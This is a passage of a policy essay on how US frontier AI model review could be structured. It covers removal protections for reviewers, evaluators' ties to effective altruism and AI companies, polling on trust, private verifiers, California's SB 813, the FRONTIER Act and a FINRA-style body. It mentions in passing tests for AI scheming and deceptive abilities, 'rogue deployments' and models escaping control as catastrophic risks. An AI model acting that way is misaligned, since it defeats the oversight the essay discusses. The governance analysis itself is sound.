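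Under the ruling, an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may still be able to have members who are protected from dismissal. The Court did not decide the Federal Reserve's position. The FTC did not qualify, because it writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them. A commission that could block an AI release would almost certainly not qualify. A body that only tested models and reported the results would have a better claim, but the Court did not define where executive power ends, and an office inside the Commerce Department would be a poor candidate. So the more power Congress gives a reviewer over AI companies, the less it can protect that reviewer from dismissal.

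Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling by arguing that if the president can't remove an official, voters can't hold the president responsible for what the official does. In a dissent quoted by Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" and accused the majority of giving the president a licence to defy the law. Roberts's argument has some force when an official decides to keep a model used by millions of people off the market, but much less when an official only tests the model. A president can take responsibility for releasing a risky model without having any say over its test score.

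A commission without protection from dismissal might still be better than a single director. A president who wanted a different verdict would have to dismiss several people, and those who remained could dissent in public. But the ruling also effectively ends the requirement that the FTC include members of both parties. A president could fill an AI commission with allies if the Senate confirmed them.

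A duty to publish seems more promising, because *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the removal of officials, not Congress's power to require reports. A law could make CAISSI publish a summary of each assessment by a fixed date, put dangerous details in a classified annex, and say when it had withheld something. If such a law had been in force in June, the instruction to stop publishing would have been illegal. The law should probably also list the subjects each report must cover, since Khanna complained about one missing subject. It would not make anyone follow the findings, and a timid director could still avoid awkward tests, but officials who overruled the testers would have to do so with the findings public.

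### The effective altruism criticism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and donors. Some members focus on global poverty or animal welfare. Others think that preventing human extinction matters most and that advanced AI is one of the most likely causes. The movement supplied much of the early money and staff for research on catastrophic risks from AI. As a result, many people who test frontier models have had some connection with it.

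In September 2026, Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to the movement and to the companies they would be checking. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano was still head of AI safety at CAISSI, the government's testing office, in July, so the same social circle extends into government. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

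METR replied that it takes no money from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing matters because it means the investigator was not married to a member of the company's foundation board while examining the company. Neither point addresses the charge about outlook, since people can share a movement's priorities without being paid to.

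AI companies and safety officials defend such ties by saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well placed to judge what models can do. The alternatives proposed that month suggest that detached experts are hard to find. Elon Musk wanted American and Chinese companies to review each other's models, which would give the job to competitors. A former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to step in. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients and have a different professional background, but Booz Allen also sells its services to the defence sector.

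The field's small size explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. METR can hardly avoid hiring from AI companies if it wants people who know how the models work. It could still keep someone with ties to a company off an investigation of that company, or ask someone without such ties to check the conclusions.

The critics have interests of their own. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies, but the White House prefers that the industry police itself, and the evaluators would be reviewing the executives' own companies. Transformer, which wants a stronger CAISSI, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, long a major funder of causes linked to effective altruism. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make any of them false.

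### Association is not evidence of a biased finding

A marriage, a former job or attendance at a conference is evidence of association, not of a biased finding. Evidence of bias would be a result that a competent outsider could not reproduce, a conclusion stronger than the data, or repeated errors in the same direction. Curi's report gives no such example involving METR, and neither does the allegation about METR's donors that Kevin Bass published the same month.

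The two criticisms also imply opposite errors. An evaluator who expects catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends at the company might play it down. METR's published work does not lean clearly either way. METR called small rogue deployments plausible, but its findings on Claude Fable 5.1 were broadly reassuring.

The closest thing to evidence of a slant is UK AISI's 2025 criticism of tests for scheming. Exaggerated conclusions in these tests make models look more dangerous, which is the error you would expect from evaluators who already worry about AI. But researchers also overstate results in fields with no connection to effective altruism, because striking findings attract attention. UK AISI also shares many of the evaluators' concerns, and that did not stop its researchers from challenging weak work.

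Regulators could test for bias directly by giving several groups with different outlooks the same version of a model, asking each to record its expectations in advance, and comparing their reports. The three outside hacking tests of GPT-5.5 came close to this by accident. The results agreed, which is mildly reassuring, but hacking tests usually have a clear measure of success. Comparing how different groups interpret signs of deception would reveal more about their outlook, because that evidence leaves more room for judgement.

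### Would more disciplines correct a shared outlook?

Reviewers from other fields would ask questions that METR doesn't, but people from different fields can still share an outlook. Effective altruism drew heavily on philosophy and economics, so a panel could add a philosopher and an economist without changing its priorities. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament came from several fields, but many of them had links to the movement.

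New reviewers also bring loyalties from their previous work. The intelligence director and the Pentagon's technology chief were chosen to help lead the Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that this choice frames model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Bringing in people from outside the AI safety community may therefore have narrowed the questions that reviewers consider. Lawyers from a civil-rights group or economists who advise technology companies would have commitments too, and these would not necessarily cancel out.

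A panel can at least avoid drawing all its members from one source. Whoever appoints them could consider where candidates have worked, who funded them and which groups they belong to, as well as what they studied. An American body could require declarations of interests like those of the EU's scientific panel and also have members declare close family ties to AI companies, which would have covered the marriage Curi reported.

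Such rules have to apply to everyone. If the Washington Post's account is right, the White House removed Burns over past work at Anthropic, yet Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, was still at CAISI three months later. A waiting period after leaving any AI company may be justified. But excluding only former employees of a company the administration is fighting with looks like a political test, and so would excluding people for believing in effective altruism.

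## Whose verdict would the public and other countries accept?

Even a reviewer with no ties to AI companies or politicians needs other people to accept its verdict. A hospital that loses a model it relied on, or a family harmed by a model that stayed on sale, can ask why that reviewer's judgement should bind them. A reviewer has legitimacy when people have good reason to accept its decisions even if they disagree with them.

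### Three grounds for accepting a verdict

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), described two sources of legitimacy. People may accept a decision because those it affects had a say in it ("input") or because it solves their problems ("output"). Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added "throughput", which is how open, fair and accountable the procedure between input and output is. Schmidt thought good results could partly make up for people having little say, and that having a strong say could partly make up for poor results. A good procedure can't replace either, but a corrupt or secretive one can undermine both.

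The table applies the three grounds to the reviewers that existed in late 2026.

| Ground | Government reviewers | Specialist evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people have a say | Fairly strong: voters can replace the politicians in charge, though only in their own country | Weak: founders, donors and AI companies settle what gets tested |
| The procedure is fair and open | Mixed: a law can require reasons and appeals, and UK AISI publishes much of its work, but the American review is secret | Mixed: METR can publish its findings on Anthropic without approval, while SecureBio needs the company's consent |
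| The results are good | Unproven: UK AISI's findings have led to fixes, but most of CAISSI's are unpublished | Unproven: evaluators have found real weaknesses, but nobody knows how many they missed |

Specialists would like people to judge them mainly on results, but a few years without a catastrophe prove little about a reviewer's skill. Until there is a longer record, the public has to rely more on the other two grounds.

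Adding disciplines to a review does not by itself give the public a say. A labour economist can estimate how many translators will lose work, but translators did not choose the economist and can't dismiss one who gets it wrong. The EU gives interest groups a separate forum. An American reviewer could take public comments on its standards, as federal agencies usually do before they adopt a rule.

### Who may decide how much risk other people bear?

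The expected gains from releasing a model may outweigh the expected losses even if the gains go mostly to the developer and its customers, while the losses from cyberattacks fall on hospital patients who never used it. No test can determine whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on how much weight to give the patients' interests.

The argument for a public decision is that the patients did not agree to the risk and cannot avoid it, so whoever imposes it on them should be answerable to them through elections, courts or both. METR's staff may be better informed than any minister, but the patients cannot remove them. An AI company's board has even less standing, since it profits from the release.

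Companies often impose risks on strangers. Car makers and chemical plants don't ask a minister to approve each product, but they operate within limits set by legislatures and courts. The argument therefore requires public control over the limit, but allows private organisations to measure whether a model stays within it. Setting the limit and measuring against it are hard to separate in practice, because a test's pass mark is partly a choice about acceptable risk. OpenAI set its own pass mark for the virology test that Astra took. A public body could set that mark after hearing from specialists, and evaluators could report the score without declaring the model safe.

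The main reply is that a public body that can't judge the evidence has authority in name only. If officials can't tell whether an evaluator's report has a serious gap, they will either approve whatever it recommends or follow the advice of whoever reaches them first. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, which followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, came close to the second outcome.

This is a good argument for giving public bodies technical staff, but a weaker one for letting specialists decide. Judges who could not perform an autopsy still decide between two pathologists who disagree. Officials could judge between evaluators in a similar way if at least two examined the model separately and the officials could order a further test. They would need staff with enough expertise to understand the disagreement, though not to repeat all the work. If there is only one evaluator and nobody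 in the ministry can question its report, the evaluator effectively makes the decision.

### The framework the White House kept secret

A government review can be closed to the public. On August 4, 2026, White House staff showed selected companies the new framework for reviewing frontier models under the June executive order. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the administration did not plan to release it. Companies that weren't invited did not know what was in it. No one said whether the "trusted partners" who get models early could include foreign governments.

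The White House declined to comment, so the secrecy has no full official explanation. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that it was unclear whether the administration was protecting national security, avoiding comments from outside researchers, or had some other motive. The closest thing to an official justification is the order, which classifies the process for benchmarking hacking ability and does not require officials to publish the framework. Classifying the tests makes sense, since the details could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass. But those risks don't explain why the rules on deadlines, eligibility and appeals should be secret too.

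De Mooy points to an American precedent for separating the two. For decades, export-control rules have published technical thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. De Mooy wants the AI review to work in the same way, with these protections:

- a published description of the abilities that trigger a review
- a maximum length, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power
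- a written explanation of each decision, with narrow redactions
- a right to appeal to a different government authority
- yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided

De Mooy also asks for published criteria for early access. About 100 organisations had it at the time, and nobody outside knew how the government had chosen them. An organisation with early access can fix its systems before its competitors see the model.

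Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complained that they had been left out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework appeared to cover only closed models, and that a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Exclusion could help open-weight developers by sparing them a review, but some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing could also face a complicated choice about whether to join a process they had not seen.

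Critics on both sides of the regulation debate objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency that people can see and question. A month after the briefing, Axios reported that people in the industry still did not know who would review the models or how to define a covered model.

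A commentary in Semafor suggests, more charitably, that the framework was too immature to contain much worth hiding. If so, the secrecy is harder to defend, because publishing the draft would have revealed little and given the excluded companies a chance to point out problems.

### What US law lets a private reviewer decide

The US Constitution limits the power that Congress can give a private reviewer, even one with published rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners fix wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

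Roughly, then, a private body may advise, propose and do the detailed work, as long as a public authority supervises it and makes the final decision. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It allowed a private company to help run a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, because the federal communications regulator stayed in charge.

These limits matter for AI because several people want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, which writes rules for brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a plan for a similar body to test frontier models, which Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, published on July 14.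 Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had proved effective, they would have to go through it before releasing a model in the US. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was considering a proposal based on the same template.

The brokerage firm Alpine Securities challenged FINRA's powers in court after FINRA tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. Expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business, so winning an appeal afterwards would have been little use. The ruling was preliminary, and it did not find FINRA unconstitutional or stop it from investigating firms, although one of the three judges would have gone further. In 2025, the Supreme Court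 declined to hear the case.

The consequences for an AI reviewer depend on what happens when it says no:

- **Voluntary testing** raises little difficulty, because the company agrees to it by contract and can release the model anyway.
- **Testing for a government decision** is also fairly safe if officials have real power to reject the evaluator's conclusion.
- **A private veto that takes effect immediately** is the most exposed to the argument Alpine made. Weeks off the market could cost an AI company customers that no later ruling would bring back.

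A court might treat a delayed release as less serious than expulsion, because the company could still sell its older models. But if a law banned any release without a private certificate, the evaluator could veto a model by refusing to certify it, whatever Congress called that power. The easiest remedy is for a government official to issue the order blocking the model, using the private evaluator's findings. If the danger were urgent, the official could impose a short hold while the government reviewed the evidence.

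Congress could also license several private verifiers, so that no single one could keep a model off the market. This might weaken any claim that a verifier holds government power, but it would let companies shop for the most lenient one, as bond sellers once did for ratings.

Alpine also argued that the president should have control over FINRA's officials, but the appeals court did not decide that question. *Trump v. Slaughter* may make that argument more attractive to a company that wants to challenge a private AI regulator.

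### Whom do people trust to test AI?

Polls measure whether people would accept a reviewer, not whether they have good reason to. They are still useful, because a review that most people distrust is unlikely to reassure the public.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has surveyed Californians about AI since 2023. In spring 2026, roughly three in four said the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio, which gives neither the sample size nor the exact question. This result supports mandatory testing but does not indicate who should do it, because a government can require a test without running it.

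Four American surveys come closer to asking about the reviewer. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey that asked a nationally representative sample who should test AI systems for safety before release. The answers add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose several. Anthropic (2026) paid for a much larger survey, in which YouGov asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

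On June 18 and 19, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whether they would trust the US government or Anthropic more "to determine whether the model is safe". On June 10 and 11, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between companies setting safety standards and checking their own compliance, and the federal government doing both.

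| Survey | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall: should run safety tests | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Anthropic: trusted with decisions about AI | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Verasight: trusted more to judge the model | Not offered | 30% | 14% |
| AIPI: should set and check standards | Not offered | 62% | 24% |

Survey respondents prefer independent experts by a wide margin when they are an option. When the only choices are government and companies, more people choose government, but the size of its lead depends on the question. In Verasight's survey, 56% said they did not know enough about the dispute with Anthropic to have an opinion. Asked about such disputes in general, 49% wanted the government to have the final say, 15% preferred the companies and 35% were unsure.

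No pollster asked people to choose between METR and a panel like the EU's. "Independent experts" could describe either, and some respondents may have been thinking of university scientists who work for neither. The polls therefore show support for independence from the companies more clearly than support for specialist organisations. They are also consistent with an arrangement in which outside experts test models and the government decides whether to block them. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 81% would let the federal government block a model found to pose a risk.

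Those two figures probably overstate how firm the support is. Verasight offered no "not sure" option on these questions and gave no arguments against the proposals. AIPI included both when it asked about government testing for national security risks, and found 59% in favour and 23% against. The questions differ in other ways too, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

People may prefer the government to a company and still not trust it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (May 2026) reported that two-thirds of 2,064 adults thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use. TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025) found that 35% of Californians trusted their state government to control AI, and 32% trusted the federal government. Trust may also depend on who is in office. The Next Web (2026)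 cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the country at least somewhat to regulate AI. A reviewer closely tied to the White House could lose one party's confidence at each change of president.

People also seem to want reviewers to look at both job loss and security threats. In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. In Verasight's, 87% were at least somewhat concerned about job loss, the same share as for biological or chemical weapons, and 90% were concerned about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Neither the June executive order nor OpenAI's four outside assessments would cover both kinds of harm.

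### Would other countries accept an American verdict?

The strongest reason to accept a US government reviewer's verdict is that voters can replace those in charge. This carries little weight for people outside the US, who use American models and can suffer from attacks carried out with them but can't vote in American elections. They have to judge the verdict on its procedure and results, much as they would a private evaluator's.

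Other governments have started to say what they want. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (launched September 21, 2026), 22 leaders asked companies to adopt independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and make sure every region has access to evaluation it can trust. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

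The 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. By October nearly 30 countries had joined what appears to be the same statement, according to Finnish foreign ministry figures cited by Jefferson Public Radio. The statement is weaker without the US, China, Britain and France, which were not among the original signatories, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. It is also not binding. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the US rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

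Britain and France joined a second statement on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, among them Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They endorsed standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. The polls and American constitutional law seem to support the same division of roles. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

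The companies made a looser promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Anthropic could therefore sign the declaration and still refuse UK AISI early access to its next model. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

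Nguyen and colleagues warn that allied officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an American reviewer funded by the AI industry settle international standards. Two of the three have worked on AI inside the US government, Nguyen at the NSA and Tabassi at the standards agency NIST. The three also think the public would not trust a body that tests for what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The body they propose would give seats to allied governments.

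The prediction that allies would refuse the verdict of an industry-funded American reviewer is untested, because no such body exists. It is reasonable for the European Commission, which now has its own legal power to examine frontier models and little reason to defer to an industry-funded substitute. Smaller countries without testing teams might accept an American report because they have nothing better. Public funding would remove only part of the objection, because allies would have just as much trouble relying on a US government review whose rules and results they couldn't see.

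Foreign publics appear to want independent testing as well. In a 2023 poll for Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the share who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. When the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked Americans who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second. In an AIPI poll, 55% of likely voters who had heard arguments on both sides favoured working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 26% were against.

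Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, thinks mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest AI companies to follow the joint call. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework for evaluating commercial AI will be very hard to create without a domestic one in the US.

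## How could government and specialists divide the work?

Any framework for reviewing frontier models must decide who sets the standard, who picks the reviewer, who tests the model, who judges the results and who can stop a release. Most detailed proposals split these jobs between public and private bodies. The main designs are licensed private verifiers, an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, a system with separate funding for standards, tools and evaluation, and a review by government staff and then by a panel of outside experts.

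### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the idea behind licensed verification in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Legislators can decide how much harm they will tolerate, but they can't specify in advance how to test a technology that changes every few months. Hadfield and Clark therefore proposed that the government set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Regulators that failed to achieve the outcome would lose their licences.

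Fathom, the policy non-profit that Andrew Freedman heads, has promoted a version with independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are private bodies that the government approves to check AI systems against public standards. Companies that chose to take part would gain a trusted label and a clearer legal position. Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator penalise its client. In Fathom's version, a verifier's only real sanction is to stop certifying the client, which also ends its own income from that client.

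In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026), Fathom argues that the system should be compulsory for companies where the danger is catastrophic. It also accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary part of the system better than the compulsory part. This is a large concession, because competition was a main reason for using private regulators.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first framework of its kind in the country, although Connecticut had authorised a voluntary IVO pilot in May.

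The bill became much weaker in the legislature. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a company could at first have defended itself in court by proving that a private regulator had certified its model. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case, so companies have less reason to pay for one.

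The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency decides who qualifies as a verifier, but the law does not require it to set a safety standard for models. Participation is voluntary, and a company that takes part picks its IVO and may pay it the market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO does the testing and judging, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a release. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

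The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, describes an earlier version that would have put a public commission of seven in charge of the standards. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI, and one each from academic safety research and civil society. Another would have represented workers' legal and economic interests. The attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board would have held the other seats. The final law sets up a system of approved specialists instead, and replaces the commission with working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency consults consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate".

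### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal plan began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would have licensed the IVOs. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also have given the office $300 million over three years, far more than it has now.

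Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. They moved the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, argues that the bill does too little to establish the office that would run the system.

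Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Congress sets the basic standard. A company must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. The definition does not cover job losses, discrimination or privacy.

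The review would then work as follows:

1. The Under Secretary licenses verifiers after examining their methods, their staff's qualifications and their independence from the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on licences.
2. Each very large developer hires a licensed verifier. The duty applies to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending during the previous three years.
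3. The verifier gets access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems. It also examines models that the company uses only internally, and can subcontract specialised tests.
4. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
5. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The verifier has another seven to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
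6. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The Under Secretary can review disputed redactions.
7. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model.

The company could release a new model between two reports because it doesn't need the verifier's approval. The verifier would have to issue an extra report within seven days of deciding that its earlier assurance no longer held.

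Several of these rules address weaknesses in the existing contracts. The government gets the report when the company does, so the company can't ask for milder wording first. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as engineers repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. But the company still chooses its own verifier, and unlike in Gujarat, the repeat checks are optional.

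The standard itself poses a harder problem. A testing laboratory can estimate how often a model helps with a dangerous task, but it has no method for deciding how much medical progress would justify a small chance of 50 deaths. The Under Secretary could answer part of this question in regulations on assessments. Without those regulations, each verifier would have to make a political choice and present it as a professional opinion.

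### What would keep the verifiers honest?

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to meet the standard. The verifier can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses, and perhaps to list every conceivable one to protect themselves.

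Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers. The bill makes a licensed verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except when its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A hospital that lost its records in a cyberattack involving the model could not sue the verifier over a careless assessment. Immunity might persuade small non-profits to take on work that could otherwise bankrupt them, but it makes losing the licence almost the only penalty that matters.

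That penalty is believable only if the government can manage without the verifier it removes. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. If the US had three competent verifiers, revoking one licence could leave two AI companies without a reviewer and overload the remaining two verifiers.

Private verifiers would also have few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a framework that also relies on private assessors, observes that there are only about five frontier labs. It suggests that a government team could therefore be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), by contrast, describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal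 regulator". Agility also depends on the law's timetable. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year to comply after the first licence. Even if licensing took no time, compulsory assessments might not begin until 18 months after the bill became law.

King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute, which lets testing methods change without a new act of Congress. That is a good reason to keep methods out of the law, but it doesn't settle whether private verifiers should do the work, because the government could update its own methods in the same way.

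The bill is still changing. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's November 19 summary described a revised bill that would keep more protective state laws, but that the revised text had not appeared a week later. In December, Transformer described the revised plan as setting no binding federal safety standards. If that doesn't change, verifiers would have less to check a company against.

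### Emergency orders and Anthropic's leaked bill

Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could stop a company from developing, releasing or even internally using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give the facts and reasons in a final order, and specify in every order what must change before it is lifted. By Anthropic's account, the letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June included neither. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act without that official's agreement, so the same kind of decision could happen again.

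In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the authorities should block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards. Fathom says that in a framework published alongside the essay, Anthropic also supported licensing evaluators, pooling the money to pay them and preventing companies from shopping for lenient ones.

The draft bill that Politico published on October 16 would require less. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

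Without licences, new evaluators could start sooner and a hostile official couldn't threaten to close one down, but the government would lose its main means of removing a careless evaluator. The requirement to go to court also has a drawback. It would have protected Anthropic from a 90-minute ultimatum, but a judge needs time and evidence, which officials may not have while a model is helping someone attack a power grid. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and any challenge comes afterwards.

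### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis's proposal of July 14 would give most of the work to one organisation resembling FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of brokerage firms. The new body would set standards and review models itself, so a company could not pick a lenient reviewer. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the minimum in the evaluators' AEF-1 standard and about five times as long as SecureBio had with Astra.

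A bad result could keep a model off the market only once review became compulsory. The rulings on private regulators suggest that a government agency would then have to issue any order blocking a model, or review the order before it took effect.

A single reviewer would not have to compete for clients, but it would still depend on the industry as a whole for money. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members more board seats than industry members. Nguyen and colleagues still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board loses sight of public priorities. For instance, a retired official with no ties to AI might join the board and later advise an investment fund that owns shares in AI companies.

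The comparison with FINRA also fails because broker inspections do not produce national security secrets, whereas a body with early access to every leading model would hold some from its first weeks. That would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. The proposal leaves open whether companies must give the body access and how it should classify its findings. The body's three subjects are close to those that specialist evaluators already test, so it would do little to bring economists or civil-rights lawyers into the review.

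### Separate money for standards, tools and evaluation

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body inspired by FINRA could work, but they would split its functions among organisations with different sources of money:

- **Specifications:** a neutral body defines what "safe" and "tested" mean. It takes no money from AI companies.
- **Shared testing tools:** the companies pay for these and lend engineers to build them, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Every evaluator uses the same tools, so people can compare the results.
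- **Evaluation:** institutions with a record of serving the public run the tests and interpret them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

Suppose the model under review can troubleshoot virology experiments. The specifications body would decide what score requires extra safeguards, which OpenAI decided for itself with Astra. Engineers paid by the industry would build the software that runs the questions and records the answers. RAND might then test the model using classified information about attackers, while the civil-rights group checked whether the safeguards wrongly refused some groups of legitimate users.

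Of the four designs, only this one includes different kinds of expertise in both standard-setting and evaluation from the start. It reserves seats for public interest organisations and allied governments, and funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. It also suits the current state of the science. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. They would also describe early results as provisional.

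The split still leaves the industry some influence, because people who build measuring tools help decide what others can measure. If the shared software handles hacking tests well but long conversations with distressed users badly, evaluators will produce more evidence about hacking. Companies could also train their models on tools they helped build. Evaluators would need the right to add their own private tests, even though those results would be harder to compare.

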